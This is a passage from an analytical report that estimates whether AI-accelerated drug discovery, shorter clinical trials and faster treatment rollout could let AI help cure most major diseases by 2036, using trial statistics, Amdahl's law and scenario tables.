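Rentosertib could still fail in later trials, as another drug for the same disease did. Pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity over 48 weeks in a Phase 2 trial with 103 patients, which was larger and longer than rentosertib's, but it failed in Phase 3 in 2023.

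Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of rentosertib's Phase 3 trial in July and dosed the first patient on September 9. Insilico plans to compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients treated for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030. Insilico began looking for a target in about 2019, so the whole process would take 10 or 11 years. AI made the early part much shorter, but the total would still be close to the roughly ten years that drug development usually takes.

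Success in the trial would be good evidence that AI can choose a useful new target, but it would not establish how often AI can do so.

### More ideas than experiments

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. The researchers reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spend most of that time on research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

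The bottleneck in research is moving toward the laboratory. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of surveyed scientists said their main obstacle had shifted over the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who said AI saves them time, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and they estimated their own time savings. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, carried out the study with MIT FutureTech, but the companies had little reason to invent a growing backlog.

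OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) suggests why the time saved may not speed up discovery by as much. It analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, though most of them based that expectation on getting tasks done faster.

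When a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, better ideas help more than additional ones. Suppose it can test ten ideas a year and one in ten is right, so it makes about one discovery a year. If AI doubles the number of ideas without improving them, the laboratory still makes about one discovery a year and its backlog grows. If AI helps it choose ideas that are right one time in five, it makes about two, with the same staff and equipment. Claude's protein designs showed this kind of improvement, working about twice as often as is typical. But laboratories can quickly test whether two proteins bind, which gives an AI far more results to learn from than slow tests of what causes a chronic disease.

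Laboratories could also test more ideas by automating experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI research systems, told Hall that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

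## How far trials and approval can be shortened

Faster discovery gives drug developers more candidates, but more than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and those that succeed take about ten years from the start of trials to reach approval. At that pace, a typical treatment that enters trials in 2027 will miss Amodei's deadline of November 2036. For his forecast to come true, trials must therefore be much shorter and far more drugs must succeed in them.

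### How long trials take and how often drugs pass

The most widely used figures come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group. BIO (2021) found that between 2011 and 2020 drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from Phase 1 to approval, and a drug in Phase 1 had a 7.9% chance of being approved. The table combines BIO's success rates for each stage with the durations in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

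| Stage | Average duration | Share that pass | Share of all drugs still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 15% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 9% |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% | 8% |

The overall rate is the product of the four separate rates, a formula that *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development* spells out:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

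In an earlier period, 2006 to 2015, Phase 2 had the lowest pass rate in every disease group BIO examined. Psychiatric drugs did worst, at 24%.

The average times for the three phases in the table add up to 9.2 years, but the median is about 8.3 years because a few very slow drugs raise the average. One of them is the antibiotic oritavancin, which European regulators authorized in 2015, almost 19 years after its trials began. Its makers had to change the manufacturing process several times, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*.

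Regulators are no longer the main cause of delay. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) reports that the FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so even an instant decision would save a typical drug less than a year. Trials, meanwhile, lengthened from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

Many sources give a success rate of 12% instead of 8%. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* takes that figure from PhRMA, the trade group of the large US drug companies. The figure originated in a Tufts University study that counted drugs, whereas BIO counts programs, each pairing one drug with one disease. If a company tests a drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, BIO records one success in five tries, while a count of drugs records one success in one try.

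The success rate also depends on the mix of diseases and the period. For 2006 to 2015, BIO found 9.6% overall and 11.9% outside cancer. The rate has dropped from the 10.4% that researchers reported in 2014, a decline that Chancellor (2024) examines for the data company Citeline. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, objected that such figures rest on fairly small industry databases, which may overrepresent some kinds of drugs. They estimated 13.8% from public and commercial records on more than 21,000 compounds. BIO's way of counting best suits a forecast about curing diseases, because a drug approved for psoriasis may have failed to treat four other diseases.

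### Eroom's law

Every failure adds to the cost of the drugs that succeed. Suppose a company spends $200 million on each drug that enters trials. Each approved drug then costs it $2.5 billion if 8% succeed, or $1.25 billion if 16% do.

Eroom's law describes the long rise in the cost of developing a drug. According to the usual figures, which OpenAI cites, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, and costs double roughly every nine years. Meanwhile, chemists became 800 times as productive at making new compounds to test.

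Jack Scannell and colleagues, who coined the name "Eroom's law" in 2012, proposed four main causes for the decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending. New drugs have to improve on old ones that already work well and cost very little. Regulators add a requirement after each safety scandal and seldom drop one. Companies got used to adding staff and money without asking what they got in return. And the industry came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target, although a hit in such a test is weak evidence of what will happen in a patient. OpenAI adds the "burden of knowledge", meaning that as a field grows, scientists train for longer and specialize more narrowly, so fewer of them notice connections between fields.

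AI could plausibly help with the last two of these causes. It can read across fields, and it might predict effects in patients better than a screening test. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well laboratory tests predict results in people can be worth more than testing ten times as many molecules. But even with AI, new drugs will still have to be better than the old ones.

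Eroom's law is also a weaker guide to the next decade than to the past seven decades. Scannell and others reported in 2020 that the decline in new drugs per research dollar had stopped around 2010, partly because companies had better genetic evidence for their targets and had moved toward rare diseases. OpenAI, which sells AI to drug companies, writes as if the decline were continuing. Even if it is, better-chosen targets could produce more medicines.

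### Waiting that developers can cut

For much of those ten years, nobody is learning anything about the drug. Before a trial starts, its sponsor writes a detailed plan, seeks approval from regulators and ethics committees, and negotiates a contract with each hospital. The hospitals then look for patients who meet the criteria. After the last visit, the sponsor cleans and analyzes the data, writes a report, and decides whether to go on. If it does, it raises the money and negotiates new contracts for the next phase.

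Vas Narasimhan of Novartis estimates that a finished drug candidate takes about 12 years to reach approval, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He divides that time into waits for information, waits for operations and waits for biology, which covers tests in cells, animals and people. He thinks AI could sharply cut the first two, which make up roughly 40% of the total, and this might shorten the whole process to seven or eight years.

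His numbers leave little room for a timeline of less than eight years. Forty percent of 12 years is 4.8 years, so removing all of that waiting would leave 7.2 years, and AI would have to remove more than four fifths of it just to reach eight. Going much below seven would require shorter tests in animals and people, and he doesn't expect those to shrink much.

Companies have begun by using AI to choose hospitals and participants and to prepare documents for regulators. They told GxP News (2026) that AI makes these tasks significantly faster, but the article gives no figures. OpenAI cites one analysis in which AI tools shortened trials by more than 20%. A 20% cut would take about 1.7 years off the median of 8.3 years.

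China offers a partial test of how much starting trials quickly shortens drug development. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* reports that Chinese trials approved in 2023 that began recruiting the same year took only three months on average to start recruiting. Yet the innovative drugs that reached the Chinese market that year had taken 7.2 years from the approval of their first trial. Most of those drugs began testing years earlier, when trials may have started more slowly, so the full benefit of faster starts might not show up until around 2030. Almost half of the drugs that reached the market in 2022 had taken less than five years.

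Sponsors can also remove the gaps between phases by running one continuous trial. They might begin with four doses, drop the two that do worst after six months, and then enroll more patients on the others without a new set of contracts. Patients from the early part count toward the final result. But checking the data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If researchers look five times and accept any result that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing at least once. Before the trial begins, they therefore have to set a stricter threshold for each look.

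### Waiting that the disease sets

Amodei's answer to the remaining delay is that better drugs need less testing. The arithmetic supports him. In a trial that counts how many people fall ill, with equal groups and the usual standards of proof, the number of cases needed is roughly

42 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. A drug that lowers the risk by a quarter (*h* = 0.75) needs about 510 cases. One that halves it needs 88, and one that prevents 90% of cases needs only about 8. A sponsor would still have to treat far more people than that to find rare side effects.

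Cancer drugs partly support this. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* finds that drugs for selected patients, such as those whose tumors carry a particular mutation, spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Adagrasib, a drug for cancers with one such mutation, took only 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. These drugs had a quick outcome as well as a clear effect, because doctors can see within months whether a tumor shrinks.

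Trials to prevent Alzheimer's disease have no such outcome yet. The A4 trial tested an antibody called solanezumab in 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 who had amyloid plaques in the brain but normal memory and thinking. It began in 2014, took almost four years to recruit participants, and followed them for four and a half. In March 2023 its leaders announced that the drug had not slowed cognitive decline. Getting that result took nine years, even though the trial measured changes in test scores and did not have to wait for participants to develop dementia.

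A bigger trial would not necessarily have been quicker. Suppose 2% of untreated people develop dementia each year and a drug halves that risk from the first day. A trial with 3,000 people would then see about 45 cases a year and reach 88 in two years. But Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, points out that the damage begins 15 to 25 years before symptoms. People who are two years from dementia therefore already have most of it. If the drug prevents new damage but doesn't repair the old, both groups may fall ill at almost the same rate for several years. Doubling the number of participants would double the number of cases in those years, but researchers would learn little from them about whether the drug works. Guth calls for prevention trials with more than five years of follow-up.

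A trial that started in January 2027 and kept to A4's schedule would report in early 2036. If AI helped researchers recruit everyone within a year, the trial would report in 2033. To get an answer before 2030, researchers would need a marker, such as a blood test, that changes within a year of treatment and reliably predicts who will stay well. One year of recruitment and one year of treatment would then give a result in early 2029.

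Other diseases already have such markers. Trials of HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood, and they usually need a year or less. Amyloid is the obvious candidate for Alzheimer's, but two approved drugs that remove it, lecanemab and donanemab, slow decline only modestly. Guth writes that nobody has confirmed a connection between the amyloid a drug removes and the benefit to an individual patient. To validate a marker, researchers must show that drugs that improve it also prevent the disease, which takes at least a few slow trials. AI could find promising markers in existing data much sooner, but it can't supply the results of unfinished trials.

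The quickest trials may be those in people who inherit a mutation that causes Alzheimer's at a predictable age. According to Guth, an extension of one such trial in 2025 gave the first evidence that treatment before symptoms may delay dementia. This evidence is tentative, because the extension had no placebo group of its own and everyone in it knew they were getting the drug.

### Raising the success rate

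A higher success rate would increase the number of medicines approved each year, even if every trial took as long as it does now. The Decoder reports that Narasimhan sees room to double the rate from 8% to 16%. In his November interview with the *Financial Times*, he hoped for 12%.

He expects the gains to come from better predictions of safety and better-designed molecules. Those would mostly help in Phase 1, where AI-discovered drugs have already done well, and the stage-by-stage rates show how far that can go. If every drug passed Phase 1 and nothing else changed, the overall rate would be

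1 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.15

which is still short of 16%. The true figure would be lower, because some of the drugs that now fail in Phase 1 would fail later instead. Doubling the rate therefore requires more successes in Phase 2 or 3, where the usual problem is that the drug doesn't help enough. Narasimhan himself says the greatest challenge is knowing whether a target is the right one for the disease.

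Alzheimer's is the extreme example. Regulators approved only one of the 244 compounds that companies tested between 2002 and 2012 in the hope of changing the course of the disease. Guth blames institutions more than biology, since companies kept paying for large amyloid trials after similar drugs had failed and other theories were available. An AI might have chosen better because it would have had no career invested in amyloid. But better judgment alone seems unlikely to have produced a cure, since the hundreds of trials that aimed at something else failed almost as consistently, including some with drugs that demonstrably hit their targets.

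Choosing the right patients looks more promising. BIO found higher success rates in every phase for programs that used a biological marker to select participants. Those programs may have had better-understood targets, so the marker may not explain the whole difference.

Some companies now try to predict the result of a trial by simulating it. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, a Reuters report from October, describes a Copenhagen start-up called BioinvestGPT that builds virtual patients from genetic data and tests a model of the drug on them. In July it gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials, and five of the six that had reported by October turned out to be right:

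| Drug | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (muscular dystrophy) | Insignificant benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Wainua (heart disease) | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab (heart disease) | Failure of its first trial | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen (heart disease) | Success | No |

The company gave its predictions to a journalist beforehand, which makes them much better evidence than a company's own account of its past successes. But with only six trials, someone tossing a coin would get at least five right 11% of the time, and the results are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to over 99%. Someone who predicted a poor result every time would have been right in four of the six trials. The company says it got pelacarsen wrong because it had ignored inherited differences in the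 size of the particle the drug acts on, so the simulation still depended on people knowing which biology to include.

BioinvestGPT also predicts failure for two Phase 3 trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab and for Phase 2 trials of Takeda's zasocitinib in two bowel diseases, with results due by the end of 2026. These predictions are fairly likely to be right, since most Phase 2 trials fail. A Biogen executive told Reuters that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm trained on past trials may tend to predict failure. Takeda's head of research, whose company, like Biogen, has a drug at stake, doesn't think AI is close to making definitive predictions.

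Even an imperfect simulation could be useful. Suppose that 8 out of 100 drugs would succeed, and that a simulation rejects 60% of the failures but also, by mistake, 20% of the successes. About 43 drugs remain, of which 6.4 on average succeed. The success rate rises from 8% to 15%, but patients get *fewer* new medicines unless the company uses the savings to test more candidates. Testing 100 screened drugs would produce about 15 medicines, but the company would need to start with around 230 candidates. AI that finds candidates and AI that rejects them would therefore be more useful together than separately.

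Simulated patients could also replace some real patients in control groups, making trials smaller. Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the Key* (2026) reports that demand for them is growing among drug companies and hospitals in China, but that wider use depends on enough patient data and on regulators' acceptance.

### What regulators have changed

US regulators have announced many changes since 2025, but many of them are pilots or plans. The FDA decided in 2025 to phase out animal testing for new trial applications, which BioWorld says increased demand for alternatives such as miniature organs grown from human cells. That year the agency also started using AI in its own reviews, and in December it approved an AI tool called AIM-NASH for assessing liver disease in trials.

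In February 2026, Prasad and Makary set out a new FDA default under which one large trial plus supporting evidence, rather than two large trials, can be enough for approval. This will probably save more money than time, because companies often run their two trials side by side. It also weakens a safeguard against approving useless drugs, which have about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial but only 1 in 1,600 in two. How much the risk rises depends largely on how demanding the FDA is about the supporting evidence.

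In April the FDA announced two trials that report results and safety signals to the agency as they occur (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Announces Real-Time Clinical Trial Pilot Program*). AstraZeneca runs one, in a type of lymphoma, and Amgen runs the other.

Some measures for early trials took effect at once. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), published in June, clarifies which manufacturing data a company must submit before its first test in people. The agency says companies that had been sending more than they needed to can save 6 to 12 months. In September FDA (2026) opened a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions and reviews parts of an application as they arrive. The agency said first tests in people can take up to two years in the United States and go much faster in China and Australia.

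The most ambitious plan is SURPASS, a program that HHS (2026), the US health department, launched on September 30 through its research agency ARPA-H. Its vision is "a continuous learning system rather than a sequence of disconnected trials", as quoted in Jensen's *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (2026). Teams will compete for five years of funding to test trials without phases, analysis of data while a trial is still running, and automation, according to Owens' *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (2026). The program manager told Owens there was no reason not to aim to cut costs tenfold and the timeline "in half or more". ARPA-H also announced three related projects, on opening more trial sites, on data systems and on helping patients with complex cancers. The agency has already awarded two contracts, according to UT News' *UT Takes Leading Role in National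 Effort To Modernize Clinical Trials* (2026).

| Change | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA uses AI in its own reviews | May 2025 | In use |
| AI tool for assessing liver disease | December 2025 | Available for trials |
| One large trial as the default | February 2026 | Stated FDA policy |
| Trials that report in real time | April 2026 | Two test cases |
| Clearer manufacturing requirements | June 2026 | In force |
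| Faster applications for first tests in people | September 2026 | Pilot; applications closed on October 30 |
| SURPASS | September 2026 | Research program; changes no rules |

SURPASS may come too late to affect the 2036 deadline much. If it runs for its full five years and then halves the usual 10.5 years from trials to approval for every drug, a drug that enters trials at the end of 2031 would be approved in early 2037. Other companies could copy its methods sooner if early results are good.

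Doctors for America, a physicians' group that takes no money from drug companies, warns in *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) that smaller trials and simulated control groups could miss rare or delayed harms until a drug is in wide use. The group asks the government to publish the standards a model must meet before it can replace human data, and to have independent experts check those standards. This would also help people who want faster trials, because a drug that proved dangerous after a simulated trial could set the approach back by years.

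### What made COVID-19 vaccines fast

COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly trials can go. The vaccines from BioNTech and Pfizer and from Janssen each spent eight months in clinical development, while the median for infectious-disease medicines in Europe was 7.3 years. Several conditions made this possible:

- Scientists already had a good target, the virus's spike protein, from research on related viruses, and had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades.
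- Governments paid for trials and ordered doses in advance, so companies could overlap the phases and start manufacturing before they knew whether a vaccine worked.
- Volunteers were easy to find. Pfizer's main trial enrolled more than 43,000 people in under four months.
- The virus was spreading so fast that enough participants fell ill within weeks.
- The vaccines had an enormous effect. In Pfizer's trial, 8 vaccinated people and 162 in the placebo group developed COVID-19.
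- Regulators examined data as they came in and allowed emergency use after about two months of follow-up.

Money, overlapping phases and early review could speed up almost any drug, but the cost would be high. Only about 15 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 now reach Phase 3, so a company that started all phases at nearly the same time would have to pay for almost seven times as many Phase 3 trials, the most expensive kind, and most would fail. If AI could reliably predict which drugs will work, companies could afford to take this risk for many more diseases. This is perhaps the best argument that AI could shorten trials by more than Narasimhan expects.

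Rapid results are much harder to copy. A trial that waits for healthy people to develop Alzheimer's or heart failure can't finish within weeks, however much a government spends. Amodei's hope of trials that take about a year is therefore reasonable for some infections and fast-growing cancers, but for other diseases only if researchers find a reliable marker.

### From an approved cure to the end of a disease

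Approval alone would not bring about the collapse in deaths and disability that the boldest forecast describes. Trefethen lists manufacturing and access to health care among the obstacles that skeptics of rapid progress cite, and the COVID-19 vaccines faced both. At the end of 2021, a year after the first approvals, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Hepatitis C, a viral infection that can destroy the liver, is an older example. Since 2014, patients have been able to take a course of tablets, usually for 8 to 12 weeks, that cures more than 95% of them. This treatment is close to the kind of medicine Amodei hopes AI will produce. The trials were quick because the disease has an excellent marker of cure. If a patient has no detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment ends, the virus almost never comes back.

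Yet the World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people still had chronic hepatitis C in 2022, and that about 240,000 died of it that year. Only 36% of those infected had been diagnosed, since the infection often causes no symptoms for decades. Price was also an obstacle. The first of the new drugs cost $84,000 per course in the United States, although some poorer countries later bought generic versions for less than $100.

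New infections undo part of the progress. Between 2015 and 2022, doctors treated about 12.5 million people, or 1.8 million a year, while about a million people caught the virus in 2022. If cures, deaths and new infections continued at recent rates, the number of infected people would fall by roughly a million a year, reaching zero in about half a century.

Countries can do much better than that. Egypt had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C infection, at about 10% of the population. It negotiated low prices for the new tablets, made them locally, tested tens of millions of people and treated more than four million for free. By 2023 the rate had fallen to 0.38%. This is the kind of drop Amodei predicts, and it took about nine years after the new tablets arrived.

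## Combining the steps into an estimate

Egypt needed nine years to reduce hepatitis C, after researchers had already spent years discovering and testing the tablets. Forecasters have to add up all such delays between the arrival of powerful AI and improvements in patients' health. The table lists the inputs and how certain each one is.

| Link | Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs grow | Growth of training compute | 5× a year | Estimated |
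| Capability follows | Arrival of powerful AI | 2027, 2030 or 2035 | Assumed |
| Discovery speeds up | Time before human trials, without powerful AI | 5 years | Measured in a small sample |
| | Speedup of that work | 10× | Assumed |
| Tested medicines follow | First trial to approval | 7 years | Assumed; the industry's median is longer |
| | Success rate | 8% | Measured |
| | Attempts needed per disease | 1 or 2 | Assumed |
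| | New drugs in the United States | 47 a year | Measured |
| Disease falls | Approval to most patients | 3 to 9 years | Assumed; Egypt took about 9 |

The measured figures all come from medicine without powerful AI, so any figures for what powerful AI would change are assumptions. The estimate can therefore show what would have to be true for the forecast to be correct, but not how likely that is.

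### Speeding up part of a process

The estimate starts with a drug program that lasts 12 years, 5 before human trials and 7 from the first trial to approval. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a similar split at nine companies, with a median of 5.1 years from a company's first financing to its first trial and 7.9 years from there to approval. Drugs for rare diseases took a median of 7.2 years from the first trial to the application for approval, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. But IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives an industry-wide median of 10 years from the first trial to approval in 2025, so assuming 7 years favors Amodei's forecast.

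In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If *p* is the share of the time affected and *s* is the speedup of that part, Amdahl's law says that

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the example, *p* is 5/12. If AI makes the work before trials ten times as fast, the total speedup is

1 / (7/12 + 5/120) = 1.6

and the program takes 7.5 years. As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* shrinks to zero and the total speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is about 1.7. Even instant research would leave the 7 years of trials and review.

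| Before trials | Trials and review | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1× |
| 0.5 years | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6× |
| None | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7× |
| 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 4 years | 3× |

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply the same reasoning to a three-year laboratory project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and 3 months of waiting for cells or animals. They estimate that current AI could double the speed of both kinds of work, which would cut the project to 19.5 months. For a much more advanced AI, they assume that mental work goes 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster. The project then takes 3.6 months, including the 3 months of waiting, and is ten times faster overall.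 If the project had 6 months of waiting and 6 months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, the same AI would make it only 5.6 times faster.

They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about these figures, and seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. But the 12-year program would take only half a year longer if AI made the early work five times as fast instead of ten.

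### One program on the calendar

The table shows when a drug would be approved if its program started in January of the year powerful AI arrives. For comparison, it also shows the end of the ten-year window in Amodei's 2024 essay.

| Powerful AI arrives | Faster research only (7.5 years) | Instant research (7 years) | Faster research, trials halved (4 years) | End of the essay's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
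| 2027 | mid-2034 | early 2034 | early 2031 | early 2037 |
| 2030 | mid-2037 | early 2037 | early 2034 | early 2040 |
| 2035 | mid-2042 | early 2042 | early 2039 | early 2045 |

A successful program fits within the essay's window in every row because the window shifts with the date powerful AI arrives. The deadline in Amodei's video is fixed at November 2036. With trials of today's length, a program would meet that deadline only if powerful AI arrived by spring 2029. If trials took half as long, powerful AI could arrive as late as autumn 2032.

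### When the first attempt fails

Most drugs fail, so a timeline based on a single successful program makes the forecast look more achievable than it is. AI could reduce failures by choosing better targets, but it needs data from people to learn which targets are good. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo distinguishes trials that confirm whether a drug works from early trials meant mainly to show how the drug and the disease behave in the body. The early trials supply the data AI needs to improve, so the cycle of improvement can't run faster than those trials do.

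If a disease needs two complete rounds, one after the other, the program takes 15 years at 7.5 years per round, or 8 years at 4 years per round with trials halved. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the second drug would be approved in 2042, or in 2035 with trials halved. If it arrives in 2030, the dates are 2045 and 2038. The program meets the November 2036 deadline only if powerful AI arrives in 2027 and trials are halved.

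Researchers wouldn't have to wait for the whole first round, however. They often learn that a target is wrong in Phase 2. By the average durations in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, Phases 1 and 2 take up 56% of the time from first trial to approval, or 3.9 of the 7 years. If the second attempt starts at that point, the total is

0.5 + 3.9 + 7.5 = 11.9 years

or 6.5 years if trials take half as long.

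Amodei also expects medicine to need "a few tries", but he thinks a very effective drug could complete the whole process in about a year. Three tries, each with half a year of research and a year of trials, would take 4.5 years, well within his window. If the trials took 7 years per try, the total would be 22.5 years. His conclusion therefore depends much more on the assumption of one-year trials than on the tenfold speedup of research.

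Teslo objects that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. A better drug is more likely to pass, but its developer still has to recruit patients and follow them. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial, but a slow disease still takes just as long to appear in untreated people.

### Many programs at once

Latency is the time one medicine takes to go from idea to approval. Throughput is the number of medicines approved each year, and it can rise even if latency stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes this as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law: AI agents that can't finish a fixed job any sooner may still be able to do more jobs in the same time. With enough AI researchers, companies could start far more drug programs at once.

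Each program also needs patients, laboratories and eventually a factory. At a success rate of 8%, about 590 programs must enter trials each year to produce 47 approvals. Ten times as many approvals would require about 5,900 programs, unless the success rate rose. There is little spare capacity for that many. More than half of trial sites say they lack capacity, according to Bain's *How to break through pharma's innovation bottleneck with AI*. Works in Progress' *Cure all diseases* adds that about half of trials recruit fewer participants than planned and only one in five finishes on time.

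The industry doesn't seem to be preparing for a tenfold increase either. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites a survey suggesting that the number of new drug programs could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. Growth of 10% over that period is only 2% to 3% a year. Companies might expand much faster once they had very good candidates, but osteoporosis suggests they might not. Teslo writes that a rat model predicts the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% succeed in Phase 3, compared with 58% of drugs in general. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

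Shorter trials could increase the number of treatments developed as well as deliver each one sooner. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner increases investment by 7% to 23%. If that effect compounded over 3.5 years, investment would rise by 27% to 106%.

A higher success rate would produce more medicines from the same number of programs. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programs at small drug companies recently passed Phase 1, well above the rate for similar programs without AI. The AI-enabled programs did no better than the others in Phase 2. If 75% of all programs passed Phase 1, instead of the 52% in BIO's figures, and later success rates stayed the same, approvals would rise by 44%, from 47 a year to about 68. Roland cautions that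 the group was small, and success rates across the industry haven't changed.

### How many approvals it would take

The FDA's main drug center approved 46 new drugs in 2025, close to its ten-year average of 47, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Hume (2026), in *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, counted 46 by mid-October 2026, a pace of about 58 a year, just short of the record of 59 set in 2018. Worldwide, companies launched 79 new drugs in 2025. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) projects no growth over the next five years, with an average of 70 to 80 launches a year, based on the drugs now in late-stage trials and on past success rates.

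The test of Amodei's forecast used a list of the 20 most harmful diseases and took "most" to mean 11 of them. Suppose each of the 11 needs five very effective drugs, because patients differ and many diseases have several forms. That makes 55 drugs. The FDA already approves far more than that, about 470 a decade, but few of them are good enough. Half of those approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, and many of the rest were for conditions such as hives, dry eye and hot flashes. If one new drug in 50 halves the main harm of a disease on the list, which is a guess, a decade produces about nine such drugs. Getting to 55 would take either six times as many approvals at today's quality or raising the share of excellent drugs to about one in nine. Raising quality would probably be easier for AI, since that doesn't require six times as many patients in trials.

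The delay before approval makes the target harder to reach. If the first drugs from powerful AI are approved at the start of 2031, there is time for only about 270 US approvals before November 2036, and one in five would have to be excellent.

A broader reading of "most diseases" requires far more. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* sorts the causes of ill health worldwide into 375 categories. Developing five drugs for each of half these categories would require about 940 approvals, which would take 20 years at the FDA's current pace, even if every approved drug were excellent. According to Narasimhan's figures in The Decoder, the big drug companies have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years.

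### Three cases

The three cases below combine these inputs. The pessimistic case uses the twofold research speedup that Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate for current AI, today's median trial time, and the nine years treatment took to spread in Egypt. The dates are for the first wave of medicines that powerful AI helps create. Convincing trial results come about a year before approval.

| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
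|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives | 2035 | 2030 | 2027 |
| Work before trials | 2× faster | 10× faster | 10× faster |
| First trial to approval | 10 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| Attempts | Two complete rounds | Second starts after Phase 2 | One |
| Approval to most patients | 9 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| **First approvals** | 2060 | late 2041 | early 2031 |
| **Most patients treated** | 2069 | late 2046 | early 2034 |
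| Promising treatments by the end of 2031 | No | No | Yes |
| Approved treatments by autumn 2036 | No | No | Yes, if enough are excellent |
| Collapse in deaths and disability in 2036 | No | No | Very unlikely |

The central case is called "central" only because it lies between the other two. Its arrival date is much earlier than the 2047 and 2050 that outside forecasters gave for a similar milestone, and its trials are shorter than today's. Even so, it finishes about five years after the video's deadline of November 2036 and almost two years after the essay's ten-year window closes.

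Even the optimistic case probably fails the last test, because a 95% fall requires nearly perfect treatments for nearly everyone. If treatments removed 90% of the harm from all 20 diseases and reached 90% of patients, the harm would fall by

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

To reach 95%, both figures would have to be about 97.5%. Treating only 11 of the 20 would fall far short, however good the drugs were.

The model may underestimate the chance of passing the earliest test, since it ignores medicines that researchers start developing before powerful AI exists. In August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib for metastatic pancreatic cancer, and Hume reports that it doubled median survival in previously treated patients. If the risk of death is constant over time, doubling median survival means halving that risk. A few more results like this in the 20 diseases would make the claim about promising treatments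 more likely to come true by 2031. Today's AI probably can't do much to improve drugs already in trials, as *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues. Developers can no longer change the molecule, and even excluding a group of patients may delay a trial by three to six months.

### What moves the answer most

Changing one input of the central case at a time shows how much each one matters.

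| Change | First approvals | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | late 2041 | |
| Trials and review take half as long | mid-2036 | 5.5 years |
| The first attempt succeeds | mid-2037 | 4.4 years |
| Powerful AI arrives in 2027 | late 2038 | 3 years |
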